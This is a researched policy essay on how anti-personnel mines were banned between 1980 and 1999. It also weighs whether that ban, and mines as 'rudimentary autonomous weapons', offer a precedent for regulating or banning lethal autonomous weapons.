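# Landmines and the Ottawa Treaty as a precedent for banning killer robots

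## How anti-personnel mines came to be banned, 1980 to 1999

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Both sides in the debate over banning such weapons appeal to landmines. Some writers hold that a mine is already a primitive autonomous weapon, and campaigners against "killer robots", their name for autonomous weapons, have taken the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines as a model. How similar the weapons are and how similar the treaties could be are separate questions, but both depend on what governments agreed to ban in 1997 and how they reached agreement.

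### What counts as an anti-personnel mine

An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive charge with a sensitive fuse. A soldier buries it or sets it on the ground, arms it and leaves. Anyone who then steps on it or pulls its tripwire sets it off. Such mines are called victim-activated because the person harmed is also the one who triggers the mine. They can stay active for decades, even after the fighting has ended. The typical device is 7 to 16 centimetres across, according to *Humanitarian Arms Control I* (Petrova 2025), a teaching text on the mine and cluster munition bans. The simplest models cost as little as three US dollars. Armies have used them to stop enemy engineers from clearing anti-tank mines, to guard positions, and to slow attackers or steer them into the path of other weapons.

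A command-detonated mine may contain the same explosive as a victim-activated one, but an operator sets it off, for example by radio signal, and can wait if they see a child on the path. Anti-vehicle mines are usually victim-activated too, but it takes something like the weight of a car or a tank to set them off.

The Ottawa Treaty prohibits the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines, which are only part of this family. Article 2 defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and able to disable, injure or kill. The definition excludes command-detonated devices, which explode when an operator sends a signal. It also excludes mines designed for vehicles, even those with an anti-handling device, which fires when someone tampers with the mine. Petrova describes this exclusion as the treaty's one concession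 to military requirements.

*An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) describes the hard-fought negotiations over the treaty's wording from inside the delegation of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. An earlier text had covered only mines "primarily designed" for a person to set off, and the ICRC feared that a government would claim some other primary purpose for what was plainly an anti-personnel mine. Austria, which drafted the treaty, removed the word "primarily". Several states also held that a fuse that fires at a mere touch does not count as an anti-handling device, so a mine carrying one would be banned.

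Australia wanted to exempt mines whose effects could be confined to combatants. The other delegations refused, partly because they believed that no such mine existed or was being developed. The text they adopted would still ban a mine that could tell combatants from civilians, but they never had to debate fully whether it should.

### The 1980 protocol and the campaign against it

Governments had first discussed restricting mines in the 1970s. Erickson's *Changing History* recounts that a 1973 ICRC meeting of specialists concluded that some uses of anti-personnel mines could have indiscriminate effects, and called for talks on restricting or even prohibiting the weapon. At conferences in 1974 and 1976, states disagreed about whether the mines were inherently indiscriminate or whether a self-destruct mechanism would solve the problem. The major powers blamed careless use by poorer armies and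 guerrillas.

These talks produced the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980, a UN framework treaty with a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. Its Protocol II prohibited indiscriminate use of mines and restricted where armies could lay them, but did not ban any mines outright. Erickson reports that observers found it ineffective, full of loopholes and short of members. It was hard to strengthen because CCW members customarily decide by consensus, so one determined objector can block a proposal.

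Meanwhile, the problem grew. Aircraft and artillery could now scatter mines over large areas, and insurgents could afford to buy mines. By the 1990s, according to the estimate Petrova gives, mines were killing or injuring about 26,000 people a year. As wars wound down in Cambodia, Afghanistan, Angola and Mozambique, aid organisations moved in and found fields that nobody could farm and hospitals full of amputees.

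In October 1992 six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL): the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, Medico International, Human Rights Watch, Handicap International, Physicians for Human Rights and the Mines Advisory Group. Erickson points out that none came from the traditional disarmament community. Jody Williams, the coordinator, granted that a mine might be militarily justifiable on the day of the battle, but objected that it kept working after the peace. Mines were so cheap to lay and so slow to remove that clearance alone could not keep up, so the campaigners wanted to cut off the supply and make using them disreputable. The ICRC's president called for a worldwide ban in February 1994, and in March 1995 Belgium became the first country to pass a domestic ban.

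### Amended Protocol II

Campaigners persuaded France to ask for a review of the CCW. The review conference opened in autumn 1995 and closed in Geneva on 3 May 1996. More than 40 states already favoured a total ban, but the conference needed consensus and settled for stricter rules on use. It adopted these as Amended Protocol II, the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines...* (1996). Some later writers prefer this protocol to the Ottawa Treaty as a model for regulating autonomous weapons.

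It covers more weapons than the Ottawa Treaty but forbids much less. Its general rules apply to anti-personnel mines, anti-vehicle mines, booby-traps and hand-placed devices that an operator sets off by remote control.

- **Placement.** Nobody may direct these weapons at civilians, or place them anywhere except on or against a military objective. Placement is also unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. In case of doubt about a house or a school, the user must presume that it is not serving the enemy.
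- **Precautions.** Users must take "all feasible precautions" to protect civilians. In judging what is feasible they have to consider the minefield's long-term effect on local people, the possibility of fences, signs and monitoring, the alternatives available, and their own military needs. They must warn civilians in advance unless circumstances do not permit it, record where the mines are, and clear or secure them once active hostilities end.
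- **Detectability.** An anti-personnel mine must give a standard detector a signal at least as strong as that from 8 grammes of iron. Mines made almost wholly of plastic fail this test.
- **Self-destruction.** Of the anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from a distance, no more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. With a back-up that disables the mine, for instance by running down its battery, no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

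In a scattered field of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 could remain after a month and ten could still be working after four months. Hand-laid mines must meet the same standard unless the army keeps them inside a marked, fenced and guarded area and clears them before leaving. An army that loses the ground to an enemy attack is released from those duties. Governments could delay compliance for older mines by up to nine years.

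All this depends on an army keeping records, monitoring its fences and buying reliable fuses. Tollefsen and Evans, two ICRC specialists writing in 2025, argue that self-destruct mechanisms probably fail more often in battle than in tests. A mine that fails to self-destruct is as indiscriminate as any other, and clearance teams have to treat every one as live.

### Fourteen months outside the UN

Many delegates left Geneva dismayed, and Canada offered to host a meeting of states that wanted a ban. Fifty states participated fully in the meeting, held in Ottawa in October 1996, and 24 more observed. At the end, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every government to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Maslen and Herby write that this surprised the governments there. At the time, Amended Protocol II was widely thought to be the strictest agreement possible.

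Austria circulated a draft within weeks. In December the UN General Assembly voted 157 to none, with 10 abstentions, to urge states to pursue a ban. A core group of small and medium-sized states then advanced the talks at meetings in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels. Some governments wanted inspections like those in arms control treaties, but the ICRC and others argued that a clear prohibition mattered more. The final text relied mainly on annual reports, with a procedure for fact-finding missions.

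The Brussels meeting in June 1997 also settled which states could vote in the negotiations that opened in Oslo on 1 September. Of the 156 states attending, 97 signed a declaration in favour of a comprehensive ban, and only states that had formally backed it could vote in Oslo. The rest could attend as observers, like the ICRC and the ICBL. If consensus proved impossible, a two-thirds majority could decide.

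Velin (1997), in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, reported from Oslo that the conference never took a vote. The two-thirds rule still changed the bargaining, because the chairman, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, could follow the position of most delegations without having to satisfy every objector. African states made up about a third of the participants and included some of the most heavily mined countries in the world. Together they could block a two-thirds majority for any concession they disliked.

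The United States sought most of these concessions at Oslo, where, the Arms Control Association noted, it took full part in the process for the first time. It wanted to keep using mines in Korea and to keep an air-dropped pack that mixed anti-tank with anti-personnel mines. It also wanted either a right to withdraw from the treaty if attacked or a long delay before the ban applied. To save the mixed pack, its negotiators proposed counting an anti-personnel mine "near" an anti-tank mine as an anti-handling device. One delegate compared this to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow".

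On 16 September the Americans obtained a 24-hour pause for consultations, according to the ICRC's *Oslo Diplomatic Conference on an international total ban on anti-personnel landmines* (1997). Velin writes that they then withdrew to avoid a vote they knew they would lose. President Clinton defended the decision by pointing to Korea, where 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced an army of a million. He said the mines there lay in a zone without villages or civilians. The conference adopted the text on 18 September with no exception for Korea.

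Fourteen months after Axworthy's invitation, 122 governments signed the treaty in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997 (Maslen and Herby count 121). It entered into force on 1 March 1999. Its members undertake "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten, with possible extensions, to clear mined land, and those in a position to do so must help the victims. No state may join with reservations. A member may leave on six months' notice, but a member at war when the six months run out stays bound until the war ends. Five members have recently given notice.

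### Why it succeeded, and with whom

For most of their history, mines were seen as lawful, defensive and useful weapons. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) describe how the campaign set out to change that view. Figures from field hospitals revealed an injury toll that nobody had measured before, and photographs showed people who had lost limbs. Campaigners also counted abandoned farmland and lifelong medical care among the harms. Rosert and Sauer observe that campaigners presented civilians as the most likely victims despite data to the contrary.

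Supporters of a ban also argued that armies would lose little by giving up the mines. The ICRC's *Anti-Personnel Landmines*, a 1996 study of conflicts since 1940, concluded that the mines had little or no effect on the outcome of hostilities. Officers from eight countries unanimously endorsed its conclusions. The study did not settle the question, because the ICRC was already campaigning for a ban when it convened those officers, and American commanders disagreed about Korea. But it helped shift the burden of proof to governments that wanted to keep mines, which now had to show that the mines were indispensable, not just useful. Erickson thinks the low strategic value of mines also explains why the large powers that opposed the ban did not try harder to block it, and adds that the end of the Cold War had given small states more freedom to act without those powers.

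Shutting opponents out of the vote left the treaty without the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan. Russia, which had been an observer at Oslo, complained that the text ignored the legitimate interests of states that had not taken full part, and that it stood in the way of a global ban. Australia's foreign minister, Alexander Downer, said that major users and producers of mines would have nothing to do with the treaty.

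Some states that never joined the treaty nevertheless changed their conduct. Erickson finds that many non-members have generally complied with it, and Rosert and Sauer cite research crediting it with a "social power" over them. Of more than 50 countries that once made anti-personnel mines, Petrova counts 12 that remained producers in 2023, only five of them believed to be active. The treaty can be credited with helping to sustain restraint in the mine trade but not with starting it, because trade had all but stopped by the mid-1990s, before the treaty existed. The United States had suspended exports in 1992, and Russia had halted exports of certain types in 1994.

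The American record is better evidence, because the treaty did not bind the United States. After 1997 the country used one anti-personnel mine, in Afghanistan, and transferred none until November 2024, when it decided to supply them to Ukraine.

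## The claim that a mine is a primitive autonomous weapon, from 2012

In 2012 two texts from Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons, put mines and armed robots in the same class. In one of them, an essay, Bolton, Nash and Moyes granted that the comparison "may seem stretched", but argued that both weapons use force in response to a signal, which can be the pressure of a foot or a shape on an infrared sensor. They objected to "killing by machine", whether or not the weapon moves and however complicated it is.

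They therefore wanted a line drawn across the whole range, from anti-vehicle mines, which the Ottawa Treaty had left legal, to the most complex systems under development. They also accepted that missile defence might need separate consideration. This weakens the argument, because a system that shoots down missiles uses force in response to a signal, just as a mine does. If missile defence is acceptable, the objection must also depend on what the weapon strikes or who might stray into its path.

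The other text, Article 36's *Anti-vehicle mines, victim-activation and automated weapons* (2012), was a discussion paper for CCW delegates, and its narrower case avoids this difficulty. A victim-activated weapon can spare civilians only if its trigger does not respond to them or they stay away from it. The paper called the first condition extremely hard, if not impossible, to meet. Nothing inherent distinguishes a soldier from a civilian, and weight is a "very poor proxy" for whether a vehicle is military. Even for newer anti-armour munitions that respond to heat signatures, nobody had made clear how often a civilian vehicle would match. Keeping civilians away is hardly easier, since fences and warnings break down in war. CCW members had never insisted on keeping civilians away, and preferred to weigh civilian risk against military necessity case by case.

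Article 36 feared that mines would set a precedent for other autonomous weapons. If an army may leave a mine on a road because the expected civilian harm is proportionate, the same reasoning could permit an armed machine to travel through a district striking vehicles at random, provided that someone had judged the whole deployment proportionate. A person would approve only the launch. The rules on mines do not lead directly to that conclusion, because Amended Protocol II also requires an army to place each mine on or against a military objective, but a rule about placement offers little protection against a weapon that moves.

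Jody Williams, who had coordinated the ICBL, made the comparison more vivid in her foreword to Bolton's book *Political Minefields* (2020), which traces a long effort to avoid responsibility for violence by using remote and automated weapons. Bolton quotes the foreword in an article about the book for ICRAC, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control: the designers of armed robots are in effect making "mines that actively seek out their targets, that can follow you, that can fly". People can fence, map and eventually dig up a mine because it stays where a soldier left it. They can't do this with a weapon that follows them, although such a weapon does run out of fuel.

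The ICRC words the claim more carefully. Its adviser Neil Davison writes in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that mines "can be considered rudimentary autonomous weapons". He explains that an autonomous weapon selects its own targets, so the user switches it on without knowing exactly who or what it will strike, or when and where. Sensors then compare the surroundings with a target profile, such as the shape of a military vehicle, and a match triggers the strike. A newer ICRC paper, *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, calls this profile "generalized", meaning that it describes a type of target rather than a particular one.

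Moyes had explained how this applies to mines in *Target profiles*, a 2019 paper for Article 36. A person firing a rifle or an ordinary artillery shell chooses where and when force will land, while a person using a target profile specifies only what the weapon should hit. In Moyes's illustration, an anti-personnel mine's profile might be anything that presses on it with more than 10 kilograms, and an anti-vehicle mine's anything above 150 kilograms. The army that lays an anti-personnel mine wants to hit enemy soldiers, but the profile also includes farmers, children and cows. The anti-vehicle mine's profile is narrower because fewer things press that hard, but it still includes a loaded tractor.

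Moyes acknowledged that politics affects the choice of category. He suggested that some governments probably resist a broad category because it could include weapons they already own. Germany had proposed confining the discussion to systems that evaluate a changing situation without predefined goals. Moyes called this definition futuristic, and no mine would meet it.

### Whether a mine selects anything

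Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University Munich, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on the killer robot campaign, rejects the label "autonomous weapon" for the simplest mines in *An Ethical Mine Field?* (2024). He locates autonomy in particular functions, above all selecting and engaging targets. A tripwire mine is either off or on and does not select targets, so it has no autonomy in those functions. An anti-vehicle mine whose sensors distinguish between vehicles does select targets, and Sauer calls this autonomy, "albeit crude".

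Sauer is not defending anti-personnel mines. He argues that they cannot select targets and so cannot discriminate between soldiers and civilians, which is why most countries prohibit them.

The distinction is harder to maintain for a mine triggered by pressure. A child's weight will set it off but a mouse's will not, so it sorts whatever touches it into two groups, as an anti-vehicle mine does with a higher threshold. Sauer could reply that the lower threshold makes no distinction that matters in war, since nearly everyone old enough to walk exceeds it. But then selection is a matter of degree, and a weapon starts to count as autonomous when its sorting becomes militarily useful. That boundary is reasonable, but less sharp than "off or on" suggests.

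### The Pentagon's exclusion

American policy does not settle whether mines are autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), a directive that took effect on 21 November 2012, excludes mines. Its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also lists mines among its exclusions, and neither version gives a reason. The 2023 list includes cyber capabilities described as autonomous as well as unguided munitions, which plainly are not, so the exclusion of mines doesn't show whether the Pentagon considers them autonomous.

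The directive requires three senior officials to approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before the Pentagon develops them and again before it fields them. It exempts mines, however many sensors they carry, and its glossary does not define "mine".

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. The memorandum does not mention mines. Neither does Gallego (2026), a letter in which Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a rushed revision could weaken safeguards against friendly fire and civilian deaths. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. News searches up to early December found no reissued directive, though one may exist. The 2023 version, which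 excludes mines, is the latest known text.

### Four weapons, three tests

Four weapons show how much the definitions differ. The first two are an anti-personnel mine that fires under pressure and a command-detonated mine. The third is the PARM, a German anti-vehicle mine from the Cold War. It stands on a tripod beside the road and fires an armour-piercing warhead horizontally into a tank's side. Its trigger is a thin fibre-optic cable laid across the road, with a sensor that measures how much light passes through. A car can cross safely, but a tank sets off the weapon by squeezing the cable or, often, by breaking it with its tracks. The fourth is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition in use since the early 1990s. It circles over an area until it finds an enemy radar transmitter, then dives into it.

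The Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. Its glossary defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets.

| Weapon | Pentagon definition (2023) | ICRC's target profile | Sauer's requirement of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure-triggered anti-personnel mine | Excluded as a mine; unclear on the wording alone | Yes: weight | No |
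| Command-detonated mine | No: an operator picks the target | No | No |
| PARM anti-vehicle mine | Excluded as a mine; arguably yes on the wording alone | Yes: pressure on a cable | Yes, crudely |
| Harpy loitering munition | Arguably yes | Yes: radar emissions | Yes |

The Harpy homes in only on radar transmitters, so it meets the requirement, though Sauer does not discuss it. Just Security calls the Harpy "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Sauer also does not discuss pressure-triggered anti-personnel mines, so the "no" in the table applies the reasoning about tripwires to them.

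The command-detonated mine fails every test because a person decides when it explodes. How an army uses a much newer weapon can also determine whether it counts as autonomous. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone made by the American weapons company Anduril, as able to carry out a whole mission by itself. But an operator makes the final decision to strike, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. The Pentagon would class a drone used this way as semi-autonomous.

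The answers differ on the PARM only because the Pentagon leaves mines out of its directive. The substantive disagreement is about the anti-personnel mine. The ICRC's definition also contains the word "select", so the dispute is over what selecting requires. For the ICRC, a sensor reading that matches a profile is enough, because it is concerned about users not knowing what the weapon will hit. Sauer is concerned about transferring a decision from a person to a machine, and an anti-personnel mine involves no decision to transfer, since the soldier has left and a spring or a wire triggers it.

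The choice between these views affects what precedent the mine ban can set. If the ICRC is right, most governments have already outlawed one kind of autonomous weapon, and a ban on others that target people would extend existing law. If Sauer is right, they outlawed a weapon that could not discriminate, so the ban is no argument against autonomous weapons capable of discriminating. The refusal of Australia's proposed exemption supports the ICRC's view only to a limited extent, because the delegations never fully debated the case on which the two views differ.

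### The school bus and the tank

Palmer Luckey, a founder of Anduril, uses mines to argue for more machine intelligence in weapons. In a talk at Pepperdine University in 2024, he asked where the moral high ground was in a landmine that could not tell a school bus full of kids from a Russian tank. He repeated the comparison in a 2025 interview on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, this time saying "Russian armor", and added that the real choice was between smart weapons and dumb ones. Anduril sells smart weapons, which is a reason to check his argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

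Luckey starts from the same premise that Article 36 put forward in 2012, that a mine's trigger cannot tell military from civilian. Article 36 wanted tighter limits on such weapons because of this, but Luckey wants to give them better sensors.

Whether better sensors would help depends on the type of mine. Adding a camera to an anti-personnel mine would not make it lawful under the Ottawa Treaty if a person's presence still set it off. A bus could trigger such a mine, but the charge is designed to injure someone on foot. A mine that destroys a bus is far more likely to be an anti-vehicle mine, which the treaty permits. Article 36 reported that these mines cause the worst humanitarian harm on and around roads. Luckey's example therefore points to a gap in the law, but it is a poor objection to the mine ban.

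The choice between smart and dumb weapons also leaves out existing alternatives. A soldier with a radio trigger can tell a bus from a tank, but has to keep watch, and the enemy may jam the signal. Governments could also restrict anti-vehicle mines more tightly, or ban them. Luckey's argument is strongest where an army is going to lay victim-activated anti-vehicle mines anyway.

### A PARM with a camera

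Several European armies are planning to do that. In 2023 Russian minefields helped stop Ukraine's counter-offensive, and the Baltic states, Finland and Poland have since begun preparing defensive lines that will include anti-vehicle mines. Sauer imagines a new PARM to consider what artificial intelligence could add to such mines.

Soldiers can switch the imagined mine on and off from a distance through an encrypted network. One of its target profiles is the T-72, a Russian battle tank. A heat-sensing camera passes images to a machine-learning model, which checks the outline of an approaching object for size, tracks and a turret, and then checks the heat of the engine and exhaust. A microphone picks up the sound, and the old fibre-optic cable still registers the pressure. The mine fires only if the object looks, sounds and gives off heat like a T-72 and is as heavy as a battle tank.

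The existing PARM does much worse. Sauer notes that a heavy civilian lorry with a pebble stuck in its tyre could press hard enough on one spot of the cable to set off the mine. The mine eventually deactivates itself, but nobody can switch it off remotely before then. The new version would let soldiers cross their own minefield safely and make clearance easier after a war.

Machine learning introduces its own errors. Sauer asks whether one false alarm in a million would be safe enough, or whether the standard should be one in ten million, but does not say what the rate would be measured against. Suppose it means one wrongful firing per million civilian vehicles. If 1,000 such vehicles a day pass a single mine, the laxer standard would produce a wrongful firing about every 1,000 days, and the stricter one about every 27 years. Ten mines along the same road would cut the first interval to about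 100 days. These averages assume that errors are independent, which they may not be if a tractor that the model misclassifies uses the same road every morning.

An enemy can also deceive sensors. Bolton recalls that in the Vietnam War communist soldiers hung bags of urine beside American "people sniffers" and played recordings of engines next to microphones, and that American aircraft then bombed guerrillas who were not there. A recording alone would not fool the imagined PARM, because every sensor must agree. Sauer suggests keeping the cable so that nobody could trick the camera into making the mine fire at a minivan. But requiring every sensor to agree makes it easier to get a tank past the mine, since the crew has to defeat only one sensor, perhaps with a screen around the turret. In *Target profiles* Moyes warns that very narrow profiles can miss real targets in this way. An army that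 sees tanks getting through will be tempted to loosen the profile, which would weaken the protection for civilians.

Sauer asks whether the mine should disable itself if its radio link fails. If it does, an enemy with a jammer can clear a path without touching a mine. If it stays active, soldiers lose the remote control that was a main reason for building it, though the better sensors remain.

Despite these problems, Sauer concludes that a mine that is less likely to hit the wrong target and easier to switch off and remove is better than one that armies may already lawfully use. The claim applies only to what Sauer calls a niche case. Anti-vehicle mines already select their targets, so better sensors improve a function that armies have already automated. The weapon is stationary, so the commander at least knows where it will strike. And a tank is a military object by nature, so targeting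 one doesn't require judging what anyone is doing.

None of this carries over easily to a drone that hunts people. Such a drone moves, may take over a choice that a person now makes, and can target civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Even the tank is an imperfect case. Ukraine also operates T-72s, so the profile cannot show whose tank is approaching, and it cannot show whether the crew has surrendered. Article 36 would also reject the starting point, because in 2012 it objected to governments accepting anti-vehicle mines at all.

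Sauer does not think governments could ban autonomous weapons outright the way they banned anti-personnel mines, because autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many kinds of weapon. He wants a binding rule requiring meaningful human control. By his definition, an operator must be able to foresee what the weapon will do, retake control at any point and answer for the result. Applied strictly, that rule would prohibit the PARM, an existing weapon that no operator can switch off remotely.

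## The killer robot campaign built on the landmine model, and its critics, 2013 to 2020

Many of the people who had won the mine ban later led the campaign against autonomous weapons. Representatives of seven non-governmental organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012 and launched it in London on 23 April 2013. In its launch statement, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) demanded a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using these weapons, through an international treaty and national laws.

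Two of the main spokespeople were Jody Williams, the ICBL's former coordinator, and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, who chaired both the ICBL and the coalition against cluster munitions, which scatter many small explosives over an area. Human Rights Watch, which had helped found the ICBL, supplied the new campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, who had worked on the mine and cluster munition treaties. The nine-member steering committee also included Mines Action Canada, the ICBL's Canadian partner, and a Japanese aid organisation that had helped persuade Japan to join the Ottawa Treaty. Human Rights Watch (2013) advertised these links on launch day.

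The campaign deliberately copied the ICBL. In *Global Campaign to Ban Killer Robots Will Sidestep Landmines*, an article the news agency IPS published three days before the launch, Goose said he envisioned the campaign "functioning in a similar fashion" to the ICBL. Like the ICBL, it was a coalition open to any organisation that supported the ban, but it grew more slowly. Horowitz and Macdonald (2017), in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, counted 64 member organisations in 28 countries four and a half years after the launch, whereas the ICBL had about 600 in more than 40 countries after four years. By May 2020 the robot campaign had 160 member organisations.

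The two campaigns also began differently. Aid workers and doctors who had seen mine injuries drove the campaign against landmines. The campaign against killer robots had academic roots. Scholars were warning about military robots by 2004, and ICRAC, the expert committee on robot arms control, was founded in 2009. Rosert and Sauer write that the issue gained political traction only after Human Rights Watch took it up.

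### Banning a weapon before it has victims

Governments banned anti-personnel mines after decades of use, but the new campaign wanted killer robots banned before armies fielded them. Paul Hannon, the head of Mines Action Canada, presented this as a lesson of the mine ban: "we should not wait until there is a global crisis before taking action". The deaths and injuries mines caused before the ban support his argument. But the hospital figures and photographs that moved governments to act also came from that crisis. The mine ban therefore shows why an earlier ban would have been desirable, but offers much less evidence that campaigners can win a ban before a crisis.

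Goose named a second model for that. CCW members adopted Protocol IV in October 1995, at the same review conference that later produced Amended Protocol II. Protocol IV prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. China and the United States had been developing such lasers, but no army had fielded them.

*Precedent for Preemption*, a Human Rights Watch memorandum to CCW delegates from November 2015, described how this happened. The ICRC had warned that the lasers would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and would spread to terrorists and criminals. Experts it convened in 1991 estimated that rich countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most. These warnings helped convince armed forces that they would be safer if nobody had the weapon. The United States had invested in the technology but was willing to join a consensus, provided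 the protocol left it free to use lasers for purposes such as targeting and range-finding. Human Rights Watch argued that a ban on autonomous weapons could likewise spare related technology, such as self-driving cars.

Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replied within weeks. Crootof drew on two historical studies to list twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed, including a weapon that is ineffective or replaceable, a narrow and clear prohibition, and violations that others can detect. For autonomous weapons, Crootof found that only one condition, an active public campaign, was clearly met. The laser ban met many more. Governments knew exactly what they were giving up, and they could still use lasers that dazzled enemy soldiers temporarily or blinded people incidentally.

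Human Rights Watch had acknowledged that blinding lasers were one type of weapon, while autonomous weapons were a broad class that could revolutionise war. It thought this made a ban more urgent, while Crootof thought it made governments less likely to agree to one. Both can be right, because governments stand to lose more by giving up a weapon that could change war. Crootof's list of conditions does not rule out a ban, however. One condition is that armed forces have not yet adopted the weapon, but governments banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 when they were already a standard weapon.

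Other critics thought the campaign was too late. The philosopher Jai Galliott objected in 2015 that such weapons already existed, citing Phalanx, a system that automatically shoots down missiles approaching a ship. Walsh (2015), who had helped publish the open letter Galliott was criticising, replied in *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly* that the letter called only for a ban on offensive weapons. He also pointed out that anti-personnel mines had existed before the Ottawa Treaty, and that governments had since destroyed 46 million of them.

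Campaigners could use the mine ban to answer the objection that it was too late to act, and the laser ban to answer the one that it was too early. But neither is a precedent for the campaign's harder task of banning a broad, militarily promising class of weapons that had not yet produced visible victims.

### Regulating robots like mines

In *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a *Yale Law Journal* article, Lewis (2015) instead recommended copying Amended Protocol II, the 1996 rules that restrict mines without banning them. Lewis assumed that the best policy is the one that most reduces suffering, and set aside the view that killing by machine is wrong whatever its consequences.

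Lewis saw three similarities between mines and autonomous weapons. Once activated, both can kill without further human input, and an anti-tank mine even has a rudimentary ability to discriminate. A commander sets limits on both, by choosing where a mine is laid and, with a robot, by giving it instructions about where it could go. The danger that either would pose to civilians depends on technical features that lawyers can write rules about, such as a mine's trigger and self-destruct timer or a robot's sensors and targeting software.

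Lewis thought robots differed from landmines in ways that made an Ottawa-style ban inappropriate. Armies could probably track robots and switch them off remotely, so the robots would not go on killing for decades after a war. Robots might also learn to tell soldiers from civilians, which no mine can do. Even without that ability, some would pose almost no risk to civilians, such as a robotic submarine operating far from any shipping.

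These differences are predictions about how engineers will build the weapons and armies will use them. A robot that loses its radio link cannot receive an order to stop, and a government may want robots because they keep working when an enemy jams communications. Lewis's point about duration is stronger, since a robot's power supply limits how long it can search for targets.

Several of the protocol's rules would carry over, some more easily than others.

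- **Where the weapon may operate.** Besides confining mines to military objectives, the protocol forbids treating several separate objectives as one large target. Lewis would keep robots away from schools and places of worship and, until the technology improved, might make it illegal to deploy them in densely populated areas. Because a robot moves, such a rule works only if the machine reliably stays inside its zone, and Lewis lists the risk of straying as something regulators should consider.
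- **Technical standards.** In place of the protocol's standards for detectability and self-destruction, Lewis proposes minimum standards for a robot's sensors and computing power and a requirement that operators can shut it off. A laboratory can easily check whether a detector finds a mine. A robot's ability to recognise civilians varies with the weather, the enemy's clothing and the latest software update, so one test would settle much less.
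- **Who answers for it.** The protocol obliges governments to punish people who use mines unlawfully. Lewis would similarly punish a commander who knowingly sent a robot with weak targeting software into a city. This translates well for reckless deployments, but it leaves open who would answer when a commander had good reason to trust the machine and it failed.

Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) answered this kind of proposal point by point. It argued that narrow cases such as Lewis's submarine prove little, because armies rarely confine a weapon to such cases once they own it. Defenders of cluster munitions used to describe a lone military target in an empty desert, but armies used the munitions in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. It also argued that rules on use would require observers to investigate every attack, whereas any use would violate a ban, and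 that repressive governments or armed groups could acquire the weapons and ignore the rules.

Lewis argued on practical grounds that powerful states would obey modest rules more readily than a ban. Lewis wrote that the major powers outside the Ottawa Treaty had "generally complied" with Amended Protocol II. In a footnote, Lewis conceded that some countries had breached the protocol, but argued that partial compliance with modest rules was better than a ban that influential states would not sign.

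But an army can follow Amended Protocol II scrupulously and still lay thousands of mines, so compliance is weak evidence that the protocol prevents much harm. A better comparison is how far each agreement changed what armies did, and by that measure the ban did better than Lewis's argument suggests. The long American restraint after 1997 went well beyond what the protocol required. Lewis acknowledged evidence that pressure from the treaty had indirectly changed American policy, and that a ban can strengthen more modest rules.

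The comparison has its own weakness, because both agreements were in force at the same time, so nobody can observe what either would have achieved alone. American restraint on mines also began before the Ottawa Treaty existed. The record fits the view that the agreements worked together, with Amended Protocol II binding some countries that rejected the ban and the ban making mines disreputable even in those countries. That would favour seeking both kinds of agreement for autonomous weapons. Lewis's last argument, that a ban is easier to build on existing rules than from nothing, also supports seeking both. The first draft of the Ottawa Treaty, for example, took its definition of an anti-personnel mine from Amended Protocol II.

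### What the new campaign could not copy

Horowitz and Macdonald attribute the success of the mine campaign to strong leadership and coordination, publicity, arguments based on the existing laws of war, and access to governments through UN meetings. By 2017 the robot campaign had all of these. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had signed an open letter calling for a ban, which brought the campaign publicity, as Princess Diana had for the mine campaign. The robot campaign argued that machines could not distinguish civilians from soldiers or weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings every year since 2014.

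The campaign lacked a weapon that resembled a mine in the politically important respects. One problem was how to define such a weapon. Horowitz and Macdonald point out that some guided missiles arguably select a target after launch, while the British government reserved the term "autonomous" for systems with advanced cognitive abilities. Rosert and Sauer argue that the problem is deeper, because autonomy is not a category of weapon. A system may be autonomous in one task and not another, or at one moment and not the next, and from outside it can look identical to a remotely operated one. Campaigners stigmatise a weapon by clearly distinguishing it from others, but here they had no distinct type of weapon to single out.

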